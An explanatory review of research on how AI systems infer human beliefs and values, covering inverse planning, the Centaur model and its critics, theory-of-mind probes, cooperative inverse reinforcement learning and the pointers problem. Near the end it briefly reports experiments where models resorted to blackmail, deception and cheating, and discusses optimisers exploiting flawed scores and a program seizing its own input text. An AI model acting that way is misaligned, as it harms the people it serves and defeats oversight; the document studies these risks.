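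The two groups of researchers asked different questions. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data, and in their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the pad. The setup already specified that people wanted to land on the pad, which ruled out reversed desires and enormous cancelling scores. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function. They also object to measuring error by the distance between scores, because if all the scores are close to zero, a reward function is very near its own reversal. A rough model of people's mistakes is probably enough when a program is given roughly what they are trying to do, but there is much less reason for confidence when it has to infer what they care about.

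It would be better still to learn people's biases from data. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt that starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and lets it adapt to someone who makes systematic ones. This starting point helps because the planner has to change much less to fit "wants to avoid hives and gives in" than to fit "wants hives and usually fails to get them". According to Hong and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a program that knows a person's type of irrationality can sometimes learn more from them than from someone who always chooses perfectly.

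People's mistakes also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for dealing with imperfect choices assume that a person's policy stays the same. Someone who crashes the lander on Monday may land it on Friday without wanting anything different, but a program built on that assumption has to explain both attempts with the same policy.

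A reward function can also predict people's judgements well and still be a poor guide to action. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained reward functions on people's choices between examples of behaviour, then had simulated robots search for the actions that scored highest. Across the tasks, the learned reward functions agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of judgements they hadn't seen before, yet searching harder for high scores cut the robots' true success by as much as 76 per cent. In one task, a robot opened a drawer in all ten attempts when it copied demonstrated behaviour, but failed in all twenty when it searched for high-scoring actions. The result bears on any helper that acts on what it has learned, although the study didn't test a wrong planner.

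## Programs that predict people without being built to ascribe beliefs

Inverse planning programs explicitly represent what a person believes and wants, though sometimes incorrectly. Many other programs that predict people have no built-in representation of beliefs or desires. Developers train them on a large number of human choices until they predict the next one well.

Suppose a man can have 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, but he takes the 3. A program trained on the choices of thousands of people between lotteries may well predict this. But he might dislike risk, distrust the figure of 80 per cent, or have miscalculated the gamble's average value. Someone investing his savings would need to know the reason, which a correct prediction of his choice would not reveal.

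A program may predict people accurately without containing anything that works as a belief or desire of the person it predicts, or it may contain such a state without using it to make the prediction. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a woman will go to the fridge at four o'clock, and researchers find a state inside it that changes whenever she sees someone move the milk. If they set that state to "garage" and the program still predicts the fridge, then it tracks where she thinks the milk is but bases its prediction on her habits.

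### How Centaur learned to predict choices

The best-known program of this kind is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, their collection of records from 160 psychology experiments, written out in plain English. The records cover about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. Each record gives the instructions and then, for each round, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened. The lottery above is one of the paper's examples. In other experiments, people chose between slot machines, memorised letters or picked the odd one out of three objects.

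Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama, which means they continued its training, on these records. They adjusted it only to predict people's responses, not the rest of the text. They trained it on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10 per cent.

Before each choice, Centaur gives every possible response a probability. Its score depends on the probability it gave to what the person actually did:

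score = −ln(probability of the actual choice)

The score is averaged over all the choices, and lower is better. A program that guesses between two keys scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a set of models based on psychological theories scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the theory-based models.

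Psychologists had designed each theory-based model for a particular kind of experiment. Prospect theory, for instance, explains choices between gambles by how much people value gains and losses and how heavily they weigh different probabilities. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one version for everybody, while Centaur could use each person's earlier choices to adapt to them.

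Centaur also predicted people well in experiments outside its training, such as a familiar game about spaceships that was changed to be about magic carpets. In a game with three slot machines, its prediction error was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the theory-based model. It predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning.

The theory-based models that Centaur beat on lotteries have one number for how much someone values a gain and another for how they weigh a probability. These numbers may be wrong, but an adviser could look them up. For the cautious man, Centaur outputs only a probability for each key.

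### Whether Centaur uses the task

One can predict someone's next choice from their previous ones without knowing what the options are. A person who has pressed the same key nine times will probably press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the theory-based models even when it was given no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

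Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. In separate tests, Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the keys people had pressed, and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Given only the keys, Centaur still beat the theory-based models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions or misleading ones, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions, although it did best with the original text.

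The order to answer J is a weaker test than it looks. Suppose someone was told to press J every time but has pressed I in half the rounds so far. We would expect that person to keep ignoring the order, and a program designed to predict people should predict the same. Removing the instructions also leaves a lot of information, because the record still shows how many points each tree earned or would have earned. Centaur's success when given only a list of keys is harder to explain away, but it covers only two tasks.

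Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 by much the same method, then removed information in stages from the records of 27 experiments. The third row of the table gives the result when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". The right-hand column shows how much of the average model's advantage over random guessing remained.

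| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| The full record | 100% |
| The record without instructions | 84% |
| The record with vague phrases in place of what people saw and earned | −12% |
| Only the possible responses and the earlier choices | −26% |

The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because the altered records were unlike anything in the training data. Liu and Ding's finding that the instructions matter little held up, but the stronger claim that earlier choices are enough did not hold on average. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds, which made little difference where the rounds were independent but a clear difference where each offer depended on the person's last answer. The models therefore seem to use what people saw and were told, although Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on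 Centaur itself.

### Predicting a choice and producing one

Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's accuracy by giving it a real person's choices so far and having it predict the next one, so its errors never built up. Namazova and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for 50 rounds and another pays out more often for the next 50. A player notices after a few rounds and switches once. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices, but it would never switch machines if it were used to generate choices without seeing the player's.

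Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices in this game better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, using its own earlier choices, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, it made many more mistakes than people do, both sticking to old rules for too long and abandoning correct ones.

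Binz and colleagues had reported success on a similar check. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and both explored uncertain options to about the same extent. Namazova and colleagues used the same kind of game but looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds left. People explore more when they have longer to use what they learn, and Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Average scores can miss such a difference because players can earn the same number of points with quite different choices.

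This weakness would matter in a robot helper because helping changes what happens next. Once the robot has brought the woman milk, the rest of her afternoon no longer follows the pattern of afternoons when nobody helped her.

### A model without a theory

The British psychologist Jeffrey Bowers called Centaur "absurd". *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story republished by Kritik Bakis, describes two of the tests he and his colleagues ran. In one, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. In the other, a reaction-time test, it would respond within a millisecond if prompted to.

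In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues make three objections to Centaur. First, they argue that Binz and colleagues did not test it severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. Second, they say it can behave so implausibly because it was built with none of the basic limits of the human mind. Third, they argue that even if it behaved just like a person, psychologists would still not know why people behave as they do. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which shows the same time as a clock with hands but works quite differently inside.

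*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude that a program works as a human mind does because its answers are human-like. The paper examines the spaceship game, in which people choose a ship, land on one of two planets and then choose an alien who may have treasure. Other language models that had no training on Psych-101, but were given some information about the game's rewards, came close to Centaur's score. The comparison is rough because Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the other models' probabilities by asking them each question 150 times.

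They also listed what a program would need in order to play the game as people are thought to play it. It should learn from each reward, combine the chance of reaching each planet with what that planet is worth, remember its first choice until the reward arrives, and have a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with remembering its first choice. They gave it no credit for combining chances with values because it has no explicit mechanism for doing so, and they treated any such behaviour as mere imitation. But a trained network might combine them in a way that no one designed, and nobody can rule this out without looking inside the network.

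These objections mostly concern whether Centaur thinks like a person. A program could help people without thinking like them, but it would need an account of what the person it is helping thinks and wants. A program that can remember 256 digits could hold such an account as well as a person could.

Binz and colleagues addressed part of the complaint about explanation in advance with an example. In one experiment, people saw what four experts thought of two products and chose one. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated an explanation of their choices: people pick the product with more favourable verdicts and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule predicted less well than Centaur, so the researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer favourable verdicts, but a more reliable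 expert had liked it. From this, the researchers worked out a new rule, a weighted average of the two methods, which predicted as well as Centaur and which anyone can read.

### What the Centaur team has reported since

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a point-by-point answer to their critics. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to its questions about a critical study before the article was published. But a larger study by many of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to the dispute. The researchers collected records from 208,021 people in a dataset called Psych-201. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 of a standard deviation on experiments that it had not been trained on. This suggests that Centaur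 learned more than the quirks of its training experiments, but doesn't show what else it learned.

The same study found that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. This happened in almost every comparison, and the gap was wider in newer models and especially large in reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb and biases, which a language model picks up from text and then loses when its makers train it to give correct answers. If so, the assistant predicts that people will reason better than they do, a mistake Stich would recognise.

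### Whether a good predictor would need beliefs anyway

Nobody designed Centaur to represent beliefs and desires, but it might have learned to because doing so helps it predict people. The main argument for expecting this is that computers have limited memory and time, which favors short descriptions of behavior.

Suppose a program has to predict where each of five people will look for any of 20 objects in a house with ten cupboards. It could keep 100 notes, one for where each person last saw each object. Or it could store a separate set of predictions for each of the 10<sup>100</sup> possible combinations of notes, but nobody could build that program. A note that someone last saw the chocolate in the blue cupboard also works much like a belief. It stays the same when somebody moves the chocolate behind that person's back, and it affects where the program predicts they will look. Desires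 save space in a similar way. Nozick's Martians could have grouped a million different movements together as ways of ordering 500 shares.

However, a program needs the notes only if it meets enough situations in which they matter. If the people in the house nearly always know where everything is, a program with one list of where things are will predict their behaviour almost as well as a program with five. Oh and Gobet's results show that testing models only on familiar cases can hide the differences between them. On experiments like those in their training, eight models of very different sizes typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 58 to 60 per cent. On 18 new experiments, the figures ranged from 36 to 45 per cent, and the larger models did clearly better.

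A short description also does not have to keep beliefs and desires separate. In the umbrella case, a program with little memory might store the belief and the desire as a single number, their product, which predicts the woman's choice equally well.

### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the general idea in 2025 with planets instead of people. They trained a program on simulated solar systems until it predicted very accurately where each planet would go next. Newton's law of gravity describes all those orbits very concisely, and if the program had come to rely on it, a little more training should have let it work out the force on each planet. After that training, its answers were still poor. When the researchers looked for formulas that fitted those answers, the ones they found made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems.

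Vafa and colleagues also found that programs trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two different positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves. That is reasonable for a program that only has to predict the next move, but it ignores other differences between the positions. A program that predicts people could similarly fail to distinguish a woman who wants milk from a woman who wants butter, since both walk to the fridge.

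These experiments show how a program applies what it has learned to a new question, which an accuracy score can't show. A different program, or one trained on more varied data, might have found the underlying structure, so the experiments don't prove that prediction never leads to it. People have also predicted orbits without knowing about gravity. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

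There is an extra reason to expect language models to represent beliefs. Much of what people write is about what somebody thought, wanted or failed to notice, so a program trained to continue such text has to predict phrases like "she thought it was in the fridge" as well as descriptions of her walking to the fridge.

### A network that watched other programs

In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind built ToMnet, an early attempt to get a neural network to predict agents from examples. It learned to predict the behaviour of simple programs that moved around a small grid collecting coloured objects. Some of these programs could see only the squares near them. In one test, a program had to fetch a star before going to its favourite object, and the objects occasionally swapped places while it was away. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but it learned to predict that a program would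 head for the object's old position if it hadn't seen the swap.

This test is close to the story of Maxi and the chocolate, and nobody had given ToMnet a rule about beliefs. But its makers had helped it by building one part to summarise an agent's past behaviour and another to process what the agent was doing now, and by training it on many agents whose behaviour depended on what they could see. The test showed that ToMnet's predictions took account of what an agent had seen. It didn't show whether ToMnet had anything like a separate representation of the agent's belief, which it could also have used to answer other questions about the agent. In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a version of ToMnet to state what agents believed, but they had to give it examples of the agents' beliefs to learn from.

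### Naming a belief and using it

A language model can answer questions about what someone believes, so researchers can compare these answers with its predictions of what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) does this with short stories. In one, Mary picks up a tin of mouldy crisps in a shop and walks to the till. In separate questions, the model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay.

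Most models correctly answered that Mary wouldn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it. GPT-3.5, an early model from OpenAI, predicted the right action only 7.6 per cent of the time, when random guessing would get about 50 per cent. It predicted that people would act on facts they didn't have, as three-year-olds do when they hear about Maxi. Larger models, including GPT-5, also did at least 30 per cent worse at predicting actions than at saying what people knew. The exception was o1-preview, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering. It predicted 84.1 per cent of actions correctly.

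*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures this difference by subtracting a model's accuracy at using mental states from its accuracy at identifying them. According to the paper, a gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both. Predicting an action also requires knowing more than the person's beliefs, according to the paper. Someone might know that Mary hasn't seen the mould and still wrongly predict what she will do next because they don't know how shops work.

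Ignorance of shops doesn't explain GPT-4o's mistakes, however. In the original experiments, it predicted about half of the actions correctly. When the researchers reminded it of its own answer about what Mary knew and told it to think about her state of mind, it got 93.5 per cent right. It could evidently identify her belief and predict her action from it, but often didn't use the belief without help. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, and o1-preview's result suggests that any remaining gap reflects what a model does by default rather than a limit on what it can do.

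It matters whether a household robot considers people's beliefs without being prompted. A robot that can explain, when asked, that the woman doesn't know the milk is finished may still act as if she knows, and so never tell her.

### Looking inside language models

A model's correct answers to questions about beliefs don't show how it arrived at them. In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang examined the internal activity of two fairly small language models as they read stories about characters with true and false beliefs. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that reads information off this activity. With it, they could determine whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true to someone who knew the whole story.

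A probe shows only that the information is present. The model might never use that information, and the probe might be detecting something that merely accompanies a belief, such as the words "did not notice". Zhu and colleagues therefore altered the models' activity along the directions the probes had found. This substantially changed the models' answers about what characters believed and what they would do, which is evidence that the models were using the information.

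Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the steps in more detail in 2025, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model links each character to a container and its contents, and looks up this link when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model also connects him with the information about her cup. When the researchers copied pieces of internal activity from one story into another, the model's answer changed as they had predicted, attributing to Bob a belief he didn't have in the story.

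This is the most direct evidence that a program trained to predict text can learn to hold something that works as another person's belief, and can use it. But the evidence comes from short, tidy stories, and Prakash and colleagues asked about beliefs directly, so looking them up helped the model answer. The model might not look up beliefs when predicting which slot machine someone will choose. Oh and Gobet say that finding out how models like Centaur predict people would take this kind of internal study.

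Both studies looked for beliefs that could be worked out from the story. Bob saw beer go into the bottle, so the researchers knew which belief to look for. It would be harder to search Centaur for what the man who turned down the gamble wants. To train a probe, someone would need records correctly sorted into people who dislike risk and people who misjudge it, and they couldn't sort them from lottery choices alone.

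## Giving a machine the human way of reading people

When Prakash and colleagues looked for Bob's belief inside Llama, they applied the human way of reading people to the program from outside. In 2019, Steiner proposed building this way of reading people into the machine itself, as an *artificial intentional stance*.

### Wanting a strawberry

Suppose you want a program to learn that you'd like to eat a strawberry. One plan is to train it to build the most predictive model it can, in whatever terms work, and then add a rule that one object in the model, you, is an agent with desires.

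Steiner argues that this rule isn't enough, because the program also has to find "eat" and "strawberry" in its model. If the model describes only molecules, it may contain neither. The programmers could define eating as the arrival of certain sugars and acids in your stomach, but then a robot could satisfy your desire with a feeding tube. When people think about someone wanting a strawberry, they think of the strawberry as something a person could pick, wash and bite into, rather than in terms of biochemistry. Steiner calls the intentional stance "infectious" because once we describe someone as wanting a thing, we have to describe the thing in human terms too.

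The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word *affordance* for what an object lets someone do. A door affords opening and locking to most of us, while an experienced burglar may see ways to get round it. On Steiner's account, a machine needs a model of the whole world in terms of what things afford people, and a special module for the human would cover only a small part of that.

The part of the machine that chooses actions must also be able to use this model. Otherwise a robot could have an excellent model of the woman in the kitchen and still not bring her milk. Steiner describes two ways to connect the two. The programmers may know where and in what format the machine stores "what the human wants", so that the planning part can look it up. Or they may have to get at it indirectly, by asking questions or giving examples.

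### Why accuracy is the wrong target

The usual way to train such a model would be to reward correct predictions. But that will always select the model that predicts best, and the artificial intentional stance is supposed to be a different model. Whenever the human way of reading people makes a mistake, training for accuracy will replace part of it with something that predicts better and may be less human.

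In *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner illustrates this with a thermostat. We might say it wants the whole house to be at the temperature on the dial. But if someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, it doesn't try to unblock them, and it behaves as if it cared only about the ground floor. If we keep revising the account to cover more situations, we end up with a device that "wants" to raise its output signal when one voltage is lower than another, and the word "wants" no longer adds anything.

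Steiner thinks people are similar. In the environment where humans evolved, Steiner would have acted like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Where shops sell Doritos, it is more accurate to predict that Steiner wants things that taste good. For someone injected with heroin, anatomy and chemistry give the best predictions. Each revision works in more situations, but anatomy and chemistry don't help anyone decide what to cook.

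Limiting a program's memory might lead it back to describing people in terms of beliefs and desires, but Steiner doubts that this would be enough, because there is more than one efficient way to describe people. Even humans have changed their psychological models over history. The machine should therefore copy the way humans model humans, which requires information from humans about humans. Its model must also be detailed enough to capture how complicated people are, but not so detailed that it no longer describes them in terms of what they believe and want.

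Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, so the builder already has a working notion of wanting that the machine could look for. Steiner answered that people use several models of themselves, all vague and fallible. The second was that people, unlike thermostats, can reflect on their desires, so a good model of human desires has to include that ability. Steiner mostly agreed, but pointed out that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a score for every possible state of the world.

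### A game in which one player knows the score

Steiner had a particular use for the artificial intentional stance in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described helping as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same score:

R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ)

Here, s is the current situation, a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>R</sub> are what the human and the robot do, and θ (theta) is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

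The game corrects two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning may start wanting coffee itself. In the game, it wants the human to get what the human wants. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. It would be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long, and to let it ask about the button with the steam symbol.

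Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the human and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she should make two staples, for 1.02 points. A robot that expects this will conclude only that she prefers staples. If it initially knew only that a paperclip was worth between 0 and 1 point to her, its estimate is now 0.25 on average, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 points, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. She therefore has a reason to teach the robot what she values, even though she gets no points for teaching itself.

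Such games are hard to solve. The original method had to work out what the human would do for every possible value of θ at once. With three actions and ten possible values, it had to compare 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using the fact that the human already knows θ. Its method also works for a human who isn't perfectly rational, but the robot must still be given a model of how the human chooses.

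Steiner objects that the game already contains a human, because the designers have told the robot which actions are hers and what kind of agent produces them. A real robot gets only data from its camera and microphone, and in a sense the whole universe produces those data. If the robot looks for an agent behind the data and can model only part of the universe, it might pick the woman together with the phone that shows her advertisements, rather than the woman alone. This pair acts as if it wanted whatever the phone advertises, so the robot would help it get that. To play the game with the woman, the robot first has to pick her out as someone who wants things, which requires the intentional stance.

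### The pointers problem

Even if the robot has picked out the right person, her desires concern things in her own picture of the world. John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, set out the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, using an idealised person who always chooses the action with the highest value of

E[u(X) | a]

X stands for everything in the person's picture of the world, u is how much they value it, and E is an average over what they think is likely if they take action a. Most of X is *latent*, which means the person infers it from what they see and hear. For example, people care about trees, cars and other people, but their eyes receive only light.

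They also care about how these things really are. A woman who wants her son to be happy at school won't be satisfied if he merely seems happy when he gets home. So a robot that tries to raise her estimate of u(X) may go badly wrong. Suppose it shows her photographs of two kitchens, each with a full carton of milk, one of which has gone sour. She can't tell from the pictures, so she ranks the kitchens equally, and the robot concludes that she doesn't mind sour milk. In Wentworth's own example, an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide. People give a low rank only to worlds where they see mass graves in the news, and the AI learns that they prefer genocides to go unreported.

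The robot could describe its possible actions and ask her to rank those instead. That works only if she can predict what the actions would lead to, and some may involve concepts she doesn't have, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering.

To satisfy u(X) itself, the robot has to find out what the things in X correspond to in the real world, or in its own model, which is known as the pointers problem. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. A person may want ghosts to really be happy, but there are no ghosts. The woman's carton is a much easier case, because she is only wrong about where it is, and the robot's model presumably contains cartons. Wentworth describes the robot as having two bad options. If it adopts her picture of the world, it also adopts her mistakes, but if it keeps its own, the things she cares about may not be in it.

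Some human concepts do seem to match something in the world. An alien could notice that trees have a lot in common, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises Wentworth's "natural abstraction hypothesis" as the claim that many different kinds of mind should arrive at the same useful summaries of the world. It disagrees, arguing that when minds do converge, it is almost entirely because they are alike. Steiner worries instead that there are too many natural abstractions, so a machine could find a good one that isn't the one we meant. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some are more natural than others, because more of the efficient ways to learn about the world favour them.

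This dispute is hard to judge from the examples people have worked through. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, says that the mathematical work keeps returning to dogs, trees, teacups and volumes of gas, and very rarely takes up friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what people care about. Its proposed test cases range from a particular ball called Bluey to monogamy and consciousness. A reader suggested adding chairs. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats belong together because one person can sit on each of them, though they have little in common physically. Being something a person can sit on is one of Gibson's affordances, and a mind that never sits down might have no use for the concept.

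Wentworth also points out that some desires can't show up in behaviour. You may want people you'll never meet to be happy, but if nothing you do affects them, no one can infer that desire from your choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes to fill such gaps by inferring values from other values as well as from actions. On this view, people's values have a rational structure, which the usual simple reward functions hide. For example, if we know that someone gives to a food bank because she can't bear the thought of hungry children, we can guess what she would want for children in a country she has never heard of.

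### Other people's judgements as evidence

Even if the machine's concepts match hers, her behaviour still fits many different pairs of planner and reward function, as the theorem shows. Choosing among these pairs requires a normative assumption, and Armstrong proposes one in *Humans interpreting humans*. He assumes that one human's model of what another human wants, and of how rational they are, is evidence about that person's actual wants and rationality.

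Armstrong starts from statements that nearly everyone accepts. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, they are probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Behaviour alone can't establish any of these, yet the person who punched you would usually agree that they were angry. Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection tends to reuse what it has already produced, so people use much the same mental machinery to assess one another and themselves.

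The case of Smith and his chocolate shows how much the assumption adds. Suppose two accounts start out equally likely: he wants to avoid hives but gives in, or he wants hives and usually fails to get them. Watching him leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose we then ask ten people who know him, and such judgements are right 70 per cent of the time. Each vote for the first account multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If nine people vote for it and one against, the odds become (0.7/0.3)<sup>8</sup>, or about 880 to 1.

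The normative assumption enters with the 70 per cent figure. We couldn't measure that figure by checking people's judgements against what Smith wants, because we would first need another way to find out what Smith wants.

If Armstrong's assumption is right, an inverse planning program's agreement with people's judgements is itself some evidence that the program is correct. Armstrong thinks researchers already rely on this without saying so. They adjust their models until the agent looks human, for example by assuming that it is nearly rational when it has few options but not when it has many. Armstrong doesn't object, as long as they admit that they are projecting their own view of human rationality, which is different from tuning a program that recognises images.

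The assumption is weakest where people disagree. Smith's doctor may say that Smith wants to be well, while his brother says that Smith thinks chocolate is worth a week of hives. Armstrong says only that such judgements are informative, and accepts that they vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. A machine would still need a way to weigh the doctor's judgement against the brother's.

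Self-deception is a harder test because it can spread. A man may say he wants to learn the piano, and believe it, yet never play the piano he owns. His friends, having heard him talk about it, say the same. Their votes aren't independent, and if all ten of Smith's acquaintances had repeated one person's opinion, the odds would be 2.3 to 1, not 880 to 1. The problem is worse if people agree because they all use the same machinery, as Armstrong proposes, since they may then all make the same mistake. A reader of Armstrong's essay raised a related doubt, that what people call their goals may be signals to one another. Someone's anger might be a passing tantrum, a joke or a serious threat, and an outsider who learned only the word "angry" wouldn't know which.

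There may not always be a fact that self-deception hides. In a discussion of *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought*, one contributor argues that you can feel you are learning about something that doesn't exist. A reasoner can keep revising its beliefs about where the gliders are in a world that has none. Similarly, the man at the piano may feel that he is finding out what he really wants, but that feeling doesn't show that there was already an answer to find.

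Culture matters because the machine has to rely on somebody's judgement about how to interpret a person, and people in Los Angeles and on Yasawa may judge differently. It could rely on people close to that person, or let the person choose whose judgement to trust. The second option seems fairer, but it already assumes that the person's wishes about how others should understand them deserve respect.

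### What language models have changed

When Steiner and Armstrong wrote these essays, no machine could hold much of a conversation about what people want, but Steiner sketched a scheme for a program to learn the stance from language. The program would learn to represent sentences and sensory data in a shared code, then choose actions that made a sentence such as "human values are satisfied" a good description of the world. Steiner found serious faults in the scheme. The program might seize control of the text it received, and it would probably not describe people the way they want to be described.

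Language models now meet much of what Steiner asked for. They learned from text that people wrote, largely about people, and that text includes words such as "eat" and "strawberry". Training for accuracy may also do less harm, because a program that has to predict how people describe one another must learn those descriptions, including their mistakes. Anyone can ask the model a question. The same text also contains a huge number of the judgements that Armstrong's assumption relies on.

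Matthew Barnett made this case in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It was partly aimed at writers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long warned about the danger of advanced AI. In an old example of Yudkowsky's, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, and the list of such things is very long. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already fill in most of that list, because it usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person.

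Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding human values, since a machine might understand them but lie about them or stay silent. People need a function they can consult about any outcome and could, in principle, connect to a planner. This is very close to Steiner's demand that the planning part be able to look up what the human wants, and Barnett thought language models were on the way to meeting it.

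*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, stating that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer both what their words meant and what they actually preferred, and that now we can. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 Transformer news article, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso likewise says that training on human text produces something that "understands human values fairly innately". Garriga-Alonso had left a job in AI safety because current methods seemed likely to be enough.

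### Answering and acting

Someone can understand what another person wants without wanting to provide it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compared this to people who learn about evolution and see that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but still use contraception. A household robot could likewise answer every question about the woman's wishes correctly and still act on something else. Barnett accepts this and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

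In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay from late 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution leaves out a difference in timing. Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have aimed people at reproductive fitness directly, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from early in training, before its makers start to shape how it behaves. Carlsmith argues that this makes those concepts more likely, though not certain, to guide its actions. Carlsmith finds the results so far mostly encouraging, since fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over to many new situations.

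Transformer mentions experiments, designed to bring out misbehaviour, in which models resorted to blackmail, deception and cheating. In a milder failure that needs no bad motive, the models tested on stories about shops correctly identified what Mary had overlooked but didn't use it to predict what she would do. Asking a model what someone wants therefore tests only one of the things a helper has to do.

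### Searching for the highest score

Suppose a robot does act on the answers. It has a language model score each possible plan from 0 to 100 for how well it would satisfy the woman, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The scores are sensible, except that one plan in 10,000 gets 100 although it is useless or harmful. If the robot considers ten plans, there is about one chance in 1,000 that a bad one is among them. If it considers 100,000, there will almost certainly be at least one bad plan with a score of 100, and no other plan can score higher. Someone who tested the language model on randomly chosen plans would find it 99.99 per cent reliable in both cases.

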